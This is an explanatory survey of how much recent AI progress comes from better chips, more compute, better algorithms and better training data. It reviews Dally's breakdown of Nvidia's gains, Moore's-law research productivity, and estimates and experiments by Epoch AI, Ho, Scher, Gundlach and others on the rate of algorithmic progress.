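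### Operations per watt

For a data centre with a limited electricity supply, operations per watt matter more than operations per dollar. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubled every two years. Data on whole data centres suggest a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Compute therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so compute per watt rose by about 43% a year.

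Efficiency still explains only a small part of the growth in a company's compute. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that, with better chips included, the company's compute grew about fourfold a year. This implies that compute per watt rose by a factor of about 1.33 a year, which accounts for about a fifth of the growth on a log scale.

On the most favourable reading of Google's results, chip layouts designed by its AlphaChip AI use 3.8% less power. That saving equals about six weeks of normal progress in operations per watt at the 40% annual rate.

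### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the H100, which came out ten years later. He attributed a roughly thousandfold gain in inference performance per chip to four causes.

| Cause | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 1.20 | 40% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 1.10 | 37% |
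| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 0.40 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 0.30 | 10% |
| Product | 1,000× | 3.00 | 100% |

The factor of 16 for number formats is consistent with how multipliers work. A circuit that multiplies two numbers combines every digit of one with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the number of digits to a quarter and the multiplier's size to about a sixteenth, which leaves room for many more multipliers.

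Specialised instructions reduce overhead. A processor has to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it works on, and for a single multiplication this can take far more energy than the arithmetic. Nvidia's newer chips have tensor cores, which multiply small matrices with one instruction and so spread the overhead over many operations. Exploiting sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The H100 can do this when at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, which doubles its peak speed.

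The thousandfold total matches data from Epoch AI. The K20X performs 3.9 × 10^12 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and the H100's tensor cores perform 9.9 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers, a 254-fold gain. Switching to 8 bits doubles the H100's speed, and sparsity doubles it again, for a total gain of about 1,000-fold.

The individual factors are harder to verify, because the speedup can also be split in another way. With 32-bit numbers and no tensor cores, the H100 is 17 times as fast as the K20X. Tensor cores working with a 19-bit format add a factor of about 7.3, and the moves to 16 bits, to 8 bits and then to sparse parameters each double the speed. These steps also multiply to about 1,000. In this split, shorter numbers contribute only a factor of 4 after the switch to tensor cores, because each halving of the format doubled the chip's speed. Dally's factor is 16 because it describes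 how much smaller the multiplier becomes.

Manufacturing also looks more important when measured by transistor count. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, roughly 11 times as many as the K20X, which had about 7 billion. Crediting manufacturing with all of that growth would raise its share from 13% to 35%. This somewhat overstates its contribution, because the H100 is also a larger chip. Better design and better manufacturing also depend on each other, since designers need transistors to build tensor cores.

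The thousandfold gain is per chip, and the gains per watt and per dollar are different. The H100 draws about 700 watts and the K20X drew 235, so the gain per watt is closer to 340-fold. The figures are also peak speeds. The last factor of 2 only helps models with the right pattern of zeros, and all the factors help less when the chip has to wait for data from memory.

Published rates of chip progress differ so much because they use different number formats. A thousandfold gain in a decade means doubling every year, close to the 1.08-year doubling time that Epoch AI lists for "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive. But performance in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by only 36% a year across AI chips, or about 22-fold in a decade. Speeds differ even on a single chip. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, performs 16 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, 31 trillion on 16-bit numbers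 and 120 trillion on 16-bit numbers with its tensor cores.

### Shorter numbers as both hardware and algorithm

Shorter number formats need both chips that support them and training methods that work despite the rounding they cause. In one common 8-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.125. If a training step should move a parameter from 1 to 1.01, the result is rounded back to 1 and the step has no effect. Researchers solved this with two algorithmic advances. They keep a more precise copy of the parameters for small updates, and they rescale numbers to stay within the range the format can express.

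Whether the gain in speed from lower-precision arithmetic counts as hardware or algorithmic progress depends on the unit. If performance is measured in operations per second, all of the gain counts as hardware progress. Epoch AI's newer measure of performance per dollar multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones scores the same at either precision. Hernandez and Brown's measure of algorithmic progress also leaves out the gain, so combining the two measures would omit it entirely.

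Sparsity also depends on both chips and models, because developers have to train or prune the model so that half of its parameters are zero. By Dally's figures, half of the thousandfold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, required changes to both chips and models. Specialised instructions, which come mainly from chip design, account for 37%, and manufacturing accounts for 13%.

### How much is left for better design

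Dally's breakdown suggests that chip designers have contributed more than factories to recent AI hardware, even if manufacturing gets 35% of the credit. But some of these gains cannot continue for long. Moving from 8 bits to 4 would make multipliers about four times smaller again, but chips such as OpenAI's Jalapeño already have 4-bit circuits, and very few bits remain to remove after that. Specialised instructions have a similar limit, because once one instruction starts hundreds of operations, there is little overhead left to save.

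The large factors also came from decisions about architecture, such as which number formats to support and what a single instruction should do. AlphaChip and most of the circuit optimisers described earlier work within an architecture that people have already chosen. Their gains of a few per cent are useful, but they don't show that AI can find an architectural improvement as important as the tensor core. Evidence of that would be gains measured on a manufactured chip from a new number format or type of instruction that an AI system proposed.

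### The research effort behind Moore's law

Better design and manufacturing both require research, and the amount needed has grown. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They defined research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate of transistor density ÷ research effort

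Doubling every two years means growing about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Research effort is measured as the industry's spending on research and development divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could employ. This effort grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level, declining by nearly 7% a year and halving about every ten years.

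One objection is that the calculation measures chip quality only by transistor density, which leaves out the lower power use, faster memory and better architectures that the research budget also paid for. The objection has force for AI chips, since Dally credits manufacturing with only a small part of their improvement. Even operations per second can miss much of what makes a chip better. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

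A broader measure of chip quality would show a smaller decline in research productivity, but probably still a decline. Suppose the quality of all chips was growing by 35% a year in 1971 and, by 2014, as fast as Nvidia's inference performance, which grew a thousandfold in a decade. That is about 69% a year with continuous compounding, or twice the rate of Moore's law. Research productivity would then have fallen to one ninth of its 1971 level instead of one eighteenth. To keep it constant, chips would have had to improve about 500-fold every year by 2014.

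*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues as evidence that steady progress in industries such as semiconductors requires ever more research effort. Even so, transistor density grew much faster than research effort, by 35% a year compared with nearly 7%. The return to research, r, is the first rate divided by the second, or about 5, which means that each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density.

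AI systems may not get the same return by supplying more research effort. Chips improved as research effort rose for decades, but the effort may not have caused all of the gain, since factories also learned from producing more chips. The data end in 2014, and the return may be lower now that transistors are closer to physical limits. A better test would follow chip companies that adopted AI research tools at different times and compare how quickly their chips improved afterwards.

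## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress

Chip sales and training records show roughly how fast compute has grown, but nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from records of past models. They estimate how much performance improves with more compute and attribute the remaining improvement to algorithms.

Estimates of this kind range from about threefold a year, for language models up to 2023, to as much as 60-fold a year, for developers who repeat what others have achieved. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The progress that increased compute does not explain also reflects better training data and errors in the compute figures, so not all of it comes from better algorithms.

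### Holding performance constant

The approach goes back to Hernandez and Brown, who fixed a level of performance and measured how much compute models needed to reach it. They used the performance of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models, and the most efficient matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year.

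The estimated contribution of algorithms depends heavily on the chosen performance level, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. An early model can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. At a hard level, an early model might need almost unlimited compute, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, raises the related problem that estimates can depend on the level of performance at which algorithms are compared. One estimate could measure how much more compute 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 models, and another how much less 2024 algorithms need to match 2020 models. The two agree only if the gain is the same at every level of performance. A statistical model can average over many levels, but it needs a lot of data and has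 to assume a formula that links performance to compute.

### The residual method

In a hypothetical example, two models from 2020 scored 40 and 50 points on a test, and the better one used ten times as much compute. A model from 2022 used the same compute as the better one and scored 60. Comparing the 2020 models suggests that using ten times as much compute adds 10 points. The 2022 model gained 10 points without any extra compute, so two years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, or about 3.2-fold a year.

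Real models rarely line up so neatly, so researchers fit an equation to many of them at once. Ho and colleagues used loss as their measure of performance. Loss falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. Their core equation is:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the time in years since a reference date. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. More parameters shrink the second term, more training data shrinks the third, and time shrinks both. The equation represents algorithms only through t.

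With the fitted values, effective parameters double every (α / a) × ln 2 years and effective data doubles every (β / b) × ln 2 years. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores on three collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7-fold gain a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). Other researchers usually quote it as threefold. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to 1.5- to 64-fold.

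The threefold figure is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

### Who gets the credit up to 2023

Extrapolating the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so on a log scale it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. However, Ho and colleagues caution that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

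They also divided the improvement in performance itself between scaling and algorithms, using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. Algorithms contributed about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one word at a time) and an improved one from 2016. They contributed only 7% between an early transformer from 2018, the design behind current language models, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Across all the pairs of models, scaling contributed 60–95% and algorithms 5–40%.

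Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed, and they think algorithms' share more likely fell because laboratories increased compute faster. The transformer was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of average progress, though the confidence interval runs from threefold to 46-fold.

A deeper difficulty is that algorithms and compute improved together. If every later model had also been larger, no equation could separate the effects of the two. The data vary enough to attempt this, but the equation treats all models from the same year as equally efficient, even though some laboratories have better algorithms than others.

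Whitfill examines the consequences in *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the equation attributes some of the gains from their algorithms to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with weak algorithms compensate with more compute, it overestimates algorithmic progress. In a simple simulation, the estimates were off by up to a factor of 4 in either direction.

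Whitfill found weak experimental evidence that the published estimate is nine times too high. Epoch AI interprets this as growth up to nine times slower, which would reduce the rate from threefold a year to as little as 1.13-fold. Ho, who wrote the original paper and Epoch AI's commentary, considers the objection potentially devastating.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

One way to reduce this bias is to measure the effect of compute only among models that use the same algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for models up to GPT-5 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first had to solve the problem that no single benchmark covers many years, because models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks.

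Their solution was to estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, on a common scale:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a much stronger model scores close to 100%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises in between. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

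They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The number k is the gain in capability from a given multiple of compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models with the same training recipe but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta and with four models each, and k averaged 0.168 across them. Using this average, they estimated that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

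The choice of family makes a large difference:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Rise in b per year | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low k means that extra compute helps little, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the result for LLaMA 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year. The sixfold figure therefore depends on twelve models from one company and on a choice about which models count as leading.

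The share of progress due to algorithms is less uncertain than the rate. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. Dividing the rises in b by 0.55 puts the algorithmic share at 47% with LLaMA 2's value of k, 55% with LLaMA's and 73% with LLaMA 3.1's.

Progress may also have sped up during the period. In the best fit, capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, algorithmic efficiency would have grown about 1.8-fold a year before the change and 13-fold after it. An acceleration could help explain why estimates that use newer data are higher. But the evidence for one is weak, because the same test found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that did not contain one.

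### Pre-training and the rest of training

Since late 2024, developers have put much more effort into post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools. Laboratories can now improve a model a great deal without better pre-training methods, so an estimate that covers only pre-training misses part of the progress.

In February 2026 Ho put the rate for all training, including post-training, at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is his judgement after reviewing the literature, and he says it might change from one day to the next. Part of the evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the newer gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

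There is less evidence about post-training. Early reasoning models were roughly ten times more efficient on some science and mathematics tests, but that was a single step, and nobody knows how often similar steps will follow. Anthropic has informally estimated a threefold gain a year from post-training. Multiplying this by threefold for pre-training gives ninefold, close to Ho's figure, but the agreement means little because Anthropic has not published a basis for its estimate.

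Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that nearly agree: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about threefold from *Price of Progress*, based on the price of running open models after removing the fall in hardware prices. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the first figure concerns pre-training, the second is a guess and the third concerns the use of finished models.

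Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach a fixed and fairly easy target, the pre-training loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, whereas tenfold a year would have given a factor of ten million over the same period. Both rates could be right for what they measure, because the GPT-2 target excludes post-training and, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found, some improvements save more compute in larger runs. The leading laboratories could narrow the range by publishing their own measurements. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns.

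### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimates concern catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve with better algorithms if compute stayed the same. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know that the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the outputs of the leading model.

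In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured catch-up between 2023 and 2025. He set a series of thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he identified the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. He then fitted a line to these models' training compute over time.

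The twelve lines have a median gain of 16-fold per year and range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. No line contains more than eight models. A weighted average gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, but he chose the weights himself.

The steepest line shows how the method can go wrong. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less compute. xAI had probably used more compute than it needed, since algorithms did not improve that much in a week. One critic suggested that Grok 3 and Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model were responsible for the high result. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong but still considered the method unreliable.

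A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. At that pace, training efficiency would improve about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length and uses many more tokens per answer, which makes it more expensive to run and offsets some of the apparent saving in training compute.

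Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher predicted that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. That date has passed, so a fair test of the prediction now requires good compute estimates for the newest small models and scores on the same version of the index.

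Catch-up rates affect how quickly capabilities spread to developers with less money. They are a poor measure of how much algorithms contribute at the frontier, because a follower benefits from compute that the leader has already used.

### Hidden compute, distillation and benchmark targeting

All these methods depend on knowing how much compute each model used, which the companies with the best models rarely disclose. Over short periods, small errors can lead to absurd estimates of progress. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the estimated compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

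Uncounted compute makes algorithms look more efficient than they are, and most records cover only pre-training. Suppose that a typical 2023 model used almost no other compute, but a 2025 model used as much compute in post-training as in pre-training. The records would then understate the newer model's compute by half. Over two years, this would inflate the apparent efficiency gain by a factor of 2, or about 1.4 per year, so a measured gain of 6 times per year would really be about 4.2 times. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most models in his data, with Grok 4 as an exception. The problem is likely to be worse for newer models.

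Records of a distilled model's training compute also usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The recorded gain is more than thirtyfold, but DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. Scher counts such gains when estimating catch-up progress, which makes sense because followers can learn from existing models. At the frontier there is no better model to learn from, so Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models. They could do so only approximately, because developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation.

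Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores could rise faster than usefulness, which would make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high. Ho makes only a modest allowance for this because some of the gains carry over to other tasks, but he has no measurement to support a particular number. Testing old and new models on benchmarks that no developer has seen would provide one.

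### Better data counted as better algorithms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes the improvement to Qwen3's data, which are more plentiful and much closer to benchmark tasks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

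The equation of Ho and colleagues cannot separate better data from better algorithms, as they acknowledged in 2024. It has a term for the amount of data but none for its quality, so better data look the same as an algorithm that learns more from each word. Millidge bases his argument on his experience in the field, not on measurements, but he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

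*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. The researchers chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and measured their performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. At the largest scale, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

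On a log scale, data account for about two thirds of the combined gain, but the exact split is doubtful. The separate gains from data and recipe multiply to 44-fold, yet when the researchers upgraded both together, efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains in compute efficiency therefore overlap a good deal, even though the gains in benchmark points mostly added up.

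The experiment's largest runs also used only 10^19 FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4. Small models have little capacity and benefit more from carefully chosen text, so data could matter less at the frontier. Some improvements to model recipes help only in large runs, or make those runs possible by keeping training stable. On the other hand, the public collections leave out the synthetic data and expert-written examples that laboratories now use, so data could matter more than the experiment suggests.

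Another small-scale measurement supports the view that algorithms in the narrow sense improve fairly slowly. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studied a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. With data and model size fixed, progress was about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 1.24-fold a year for the recipes in the Patel experiment.

Crediting data instead of algorithms changes what makes up the rest of AI progress, but not the share that compute explains. Millidge notes that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from AI laboratories. Some "algorithmic progress" therefore comes from data that laboratories buy, as they buy chips.

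### Compute and algorithms in professional work

Instead of benchmarks or loss, Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured performance by the time people need to do their work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no AI help, and paid a bonus for good work.

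People finished tasks about 8% faster for each year later that the model they used was released. Using a model with ten times the training compute reduced the time by 6.3%. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to algorithmic progress, which again means everything other than compute that improves with time, including data.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar split. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, which would save about 4.4% of the time, or 55% of the 8% total. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a 44% share for the remainder would correspond to algorithmic efficiency rising about 3.3-fold a year.

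The experiment is good evidence that newer models save more time, but weaker evidence about why. Merali randomised which model each person received, not how much compute each developer used or when it released its model. The split therefore has the same weakness as the other estimates, because the two causes rose together and there are only 13 models with which to separate them. The yearly gain is also barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), so the shares could easily be far off.

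The results also depend on how people used the models. Participants had only a simple chat window, and AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software. Better models produced better output on their own but did not improve the quality of participants' finished work. Repeating the experiment with current agents, which can operate the software themselves, might give a different split.

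### Algorithms' share of effective compute

The estimated rates can now go into the formula for effective compute. Assume that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which lies between Epoch AI's estimates for all notable models and for leading language models. If algorithmic efficiency grows r-fold a year, the share of algorithms on a log scale is:

share = log r ÷ (log r + log 4.5)

For r = 3, this is 0.477 ÷ (0.477 + 0.653), or 42%. The last column of the table shows the share from better chips, assuming operations per dollar grow 30–49% a year.

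| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms' share | Compute's share | Part due to better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 42% | 58% | 10–15% |
| 6× a year | 54% | 46% | 8–12% |
| 10× a year | 60% | 40% | 7–10% |

The rate more than triples from the first row to the last, but algorithms' share rises by only 18 percentage points because the calculation uses logarithms. The full uncertainty is larger, since Ho's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold implies a share between 32% and 72%. If the threefold estimate should be 1.13-fold, as Whitfill's weak evidence suggests, algorithms contributed only about 8%.

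The share of progress credited to algorithms depends as much on what counts as an algorithm as on the rate of improvement. If only improvements to the model and its training count, the gains of 1.24–1.6-fold a year found in the two small-scale studies would give algorithms 13–24% of the combined growth in compute and algorithms, excluding any gains from data. The share also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew only threefold a year, a tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would account for 68% of the total.

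## Experiments that separate algorithms from hardware

Compute and algorithms improved at the same time, so historical records cannot fully separate their effects. An experiment can hold one fixed and change the other. For example, researchers can train old and new kinds of model with the same compute, or run old software on new computers and new software on old ones.

For language models, such experiments account for less than a 100-fold gain from algorithms in small training runs, while Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of roughly 22,000-fold from past models. Most of the difference seems to come from two innovations that save more compute in larger runs. In older fields such as mathematical optimisation, algorithms and hardware have often contributed similar amounts, but the split varies greatly between problems.

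### Removing one innovation at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, reports the most detailed experiment on language models. The team began with ablations, in which they replaced one component at a time of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

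| Modern component | Older component | Compute saved by the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Current learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

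Together, these components saved less compute than their individual figures suggest. The team built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of everything in the table except the update rule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern design would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much better modern engines are. The 1.33 figure is uncertain, because it comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7 instead.

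The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard in language modelling before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach the same loss. According to earlier studies, innovations that the team did not test, such as better tokenizers (which split text into pieces), add less than another factor of 10. The total efficiency gain for small training runs is therefore less than 100-fold. From 2012 to 2023, that is at most about 1.5-fold a year, whereas a 22,000-fold gain over the same period would be about 2.5-fold a year.

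### Two curves with different slopes

The ablations would miss an innovation that helps mainly in large runs. To look for one, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the unavoidable loss on this text, and A and α are constants estimated from the runs. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the transformer's avoidable loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's, and changing the update rule also had little effect on the exponent.

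Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with the size of the run. At equal loss, the factor by which switching from an LSTM reduces compute is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. This factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. In the experiment, it was 7.9 at an avoidable loss of 3.4 and 29 at a loss of 2.5. An LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach 2.5 as to reach 3.4.

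The next table extends this pattern to larger runs. It also includes a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that sends each piece of text through only a few of its internal networks. The study assumes this design halves the compute needed at every scale.

| Compute given to the LSTM (smallest comparison = 1) | Transformer's saving over the LSTM | Mixture-of-experts model's saving over the LSTM | Mixture-of-experts model's saving over the transformer |
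|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8× | 16× | 2× |
| 100 | 29× | 58× | 2× |
| 10,000 | 105× | 210× | 2× |
| 1,000,000 | 380× | 760× | 2× |

The measured gain from the same mixture-of-experts model can be 2-fold or 760-fold, depending on the size of the run and the older method used for comparison. Measured gains can also grow without any new algorithms. If compute budgets rise 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM rises by nearly 50% a year on these slopes, but progress measured against last year's transformer would be zero. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Epoch AI's estimate of a steady eight-month halving time mostly results from this effect.

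### How much of the 22,000-fold gain this explains

Gundlach's team found a second improvement of this kind in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Under the Kaplan scaling recipe from 2020, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more data. The Chinchilla recipe of 2022 increases both about tenfold. The two recipes perform almost equally well at around 10^20 FLOP, but the older one wastes more and more compute beyond that. The team calculated this gain from published formulas instead of training models, and it assumed that developers had followed the two recipes.

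At 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan scaling reduces the compute needed 352-fold, and the Chinchilla correction reduces it another 3.7-fold. The reconstruction's other improvements, including mixture of experts, contribute about 2.6-fold. Together these gains multiply to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a log scale, this total is 81% of the 22,000-fold estimate, and 88% of it comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which both depend on scale.

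These totals are much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, less than half as much as AlexNet in 2012, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves far beyond that. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current one. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the recovered gain held in all these variations.

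The choice of LSTM matters too, because a better one would reduce the transformer's advantage. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that two layers did worse than one, but it left out all later LSTM variants. Counting operations could also understate the transformer's practical advantage. An LSTM has to read a text in order, so it cannot keep a highly parallel chip as busy, and the FLOP count doesn't include idle time.

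The factor of 2 for mixture of experts may be too low. A reader commenting on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post announcing the paper, pointed out that an equal-compute comparison from January 2025 implies savings of 3-fold to 6-fold, depending on what fraction of the model is active at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, both of which grow with scale. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total to about 11,800-fold and close two thirds of the remaining gap on a log scale. However, Gundlach's team considers the newer methods that use many experts to be outside the period it studied.

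The experiment therefore supports a lower rate of progress when compute stays fixed, and it casts doubt on the historical average as a measure of how often researchers find new methods. Epoch AI, which produced the original estimate, now accepts that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few such changes.

### Did growing compute lead researchers to these methods?

One reply is that the growth of compute helped researchers find these methods. A method that cuts compute 3-fold in a small experiment may look no better than a well-tuned older one, but a 100-fold saving is hard to miss. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today, so more compute reduces the skill needed to recognise a good idea. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, an older blog post, argues more broadly that there may always be many decent ideas for better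 algorithms, and that faster hardware lets researchers test more of them.

The Chinchilla correction fits this account well. It gave almost no benefit until training runs passed about 10^20 FLOP, and researchers published it fairly soon after that. Finding the error also took a series of very large training runs, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes. The transformer fits less well because its advantage over the LSTM was already about 8-fold in runs that a university could afford. Researchers didn't need frontier compute to notice it, although large budgets may have encouraged them to look for designs that use parallel chips well.

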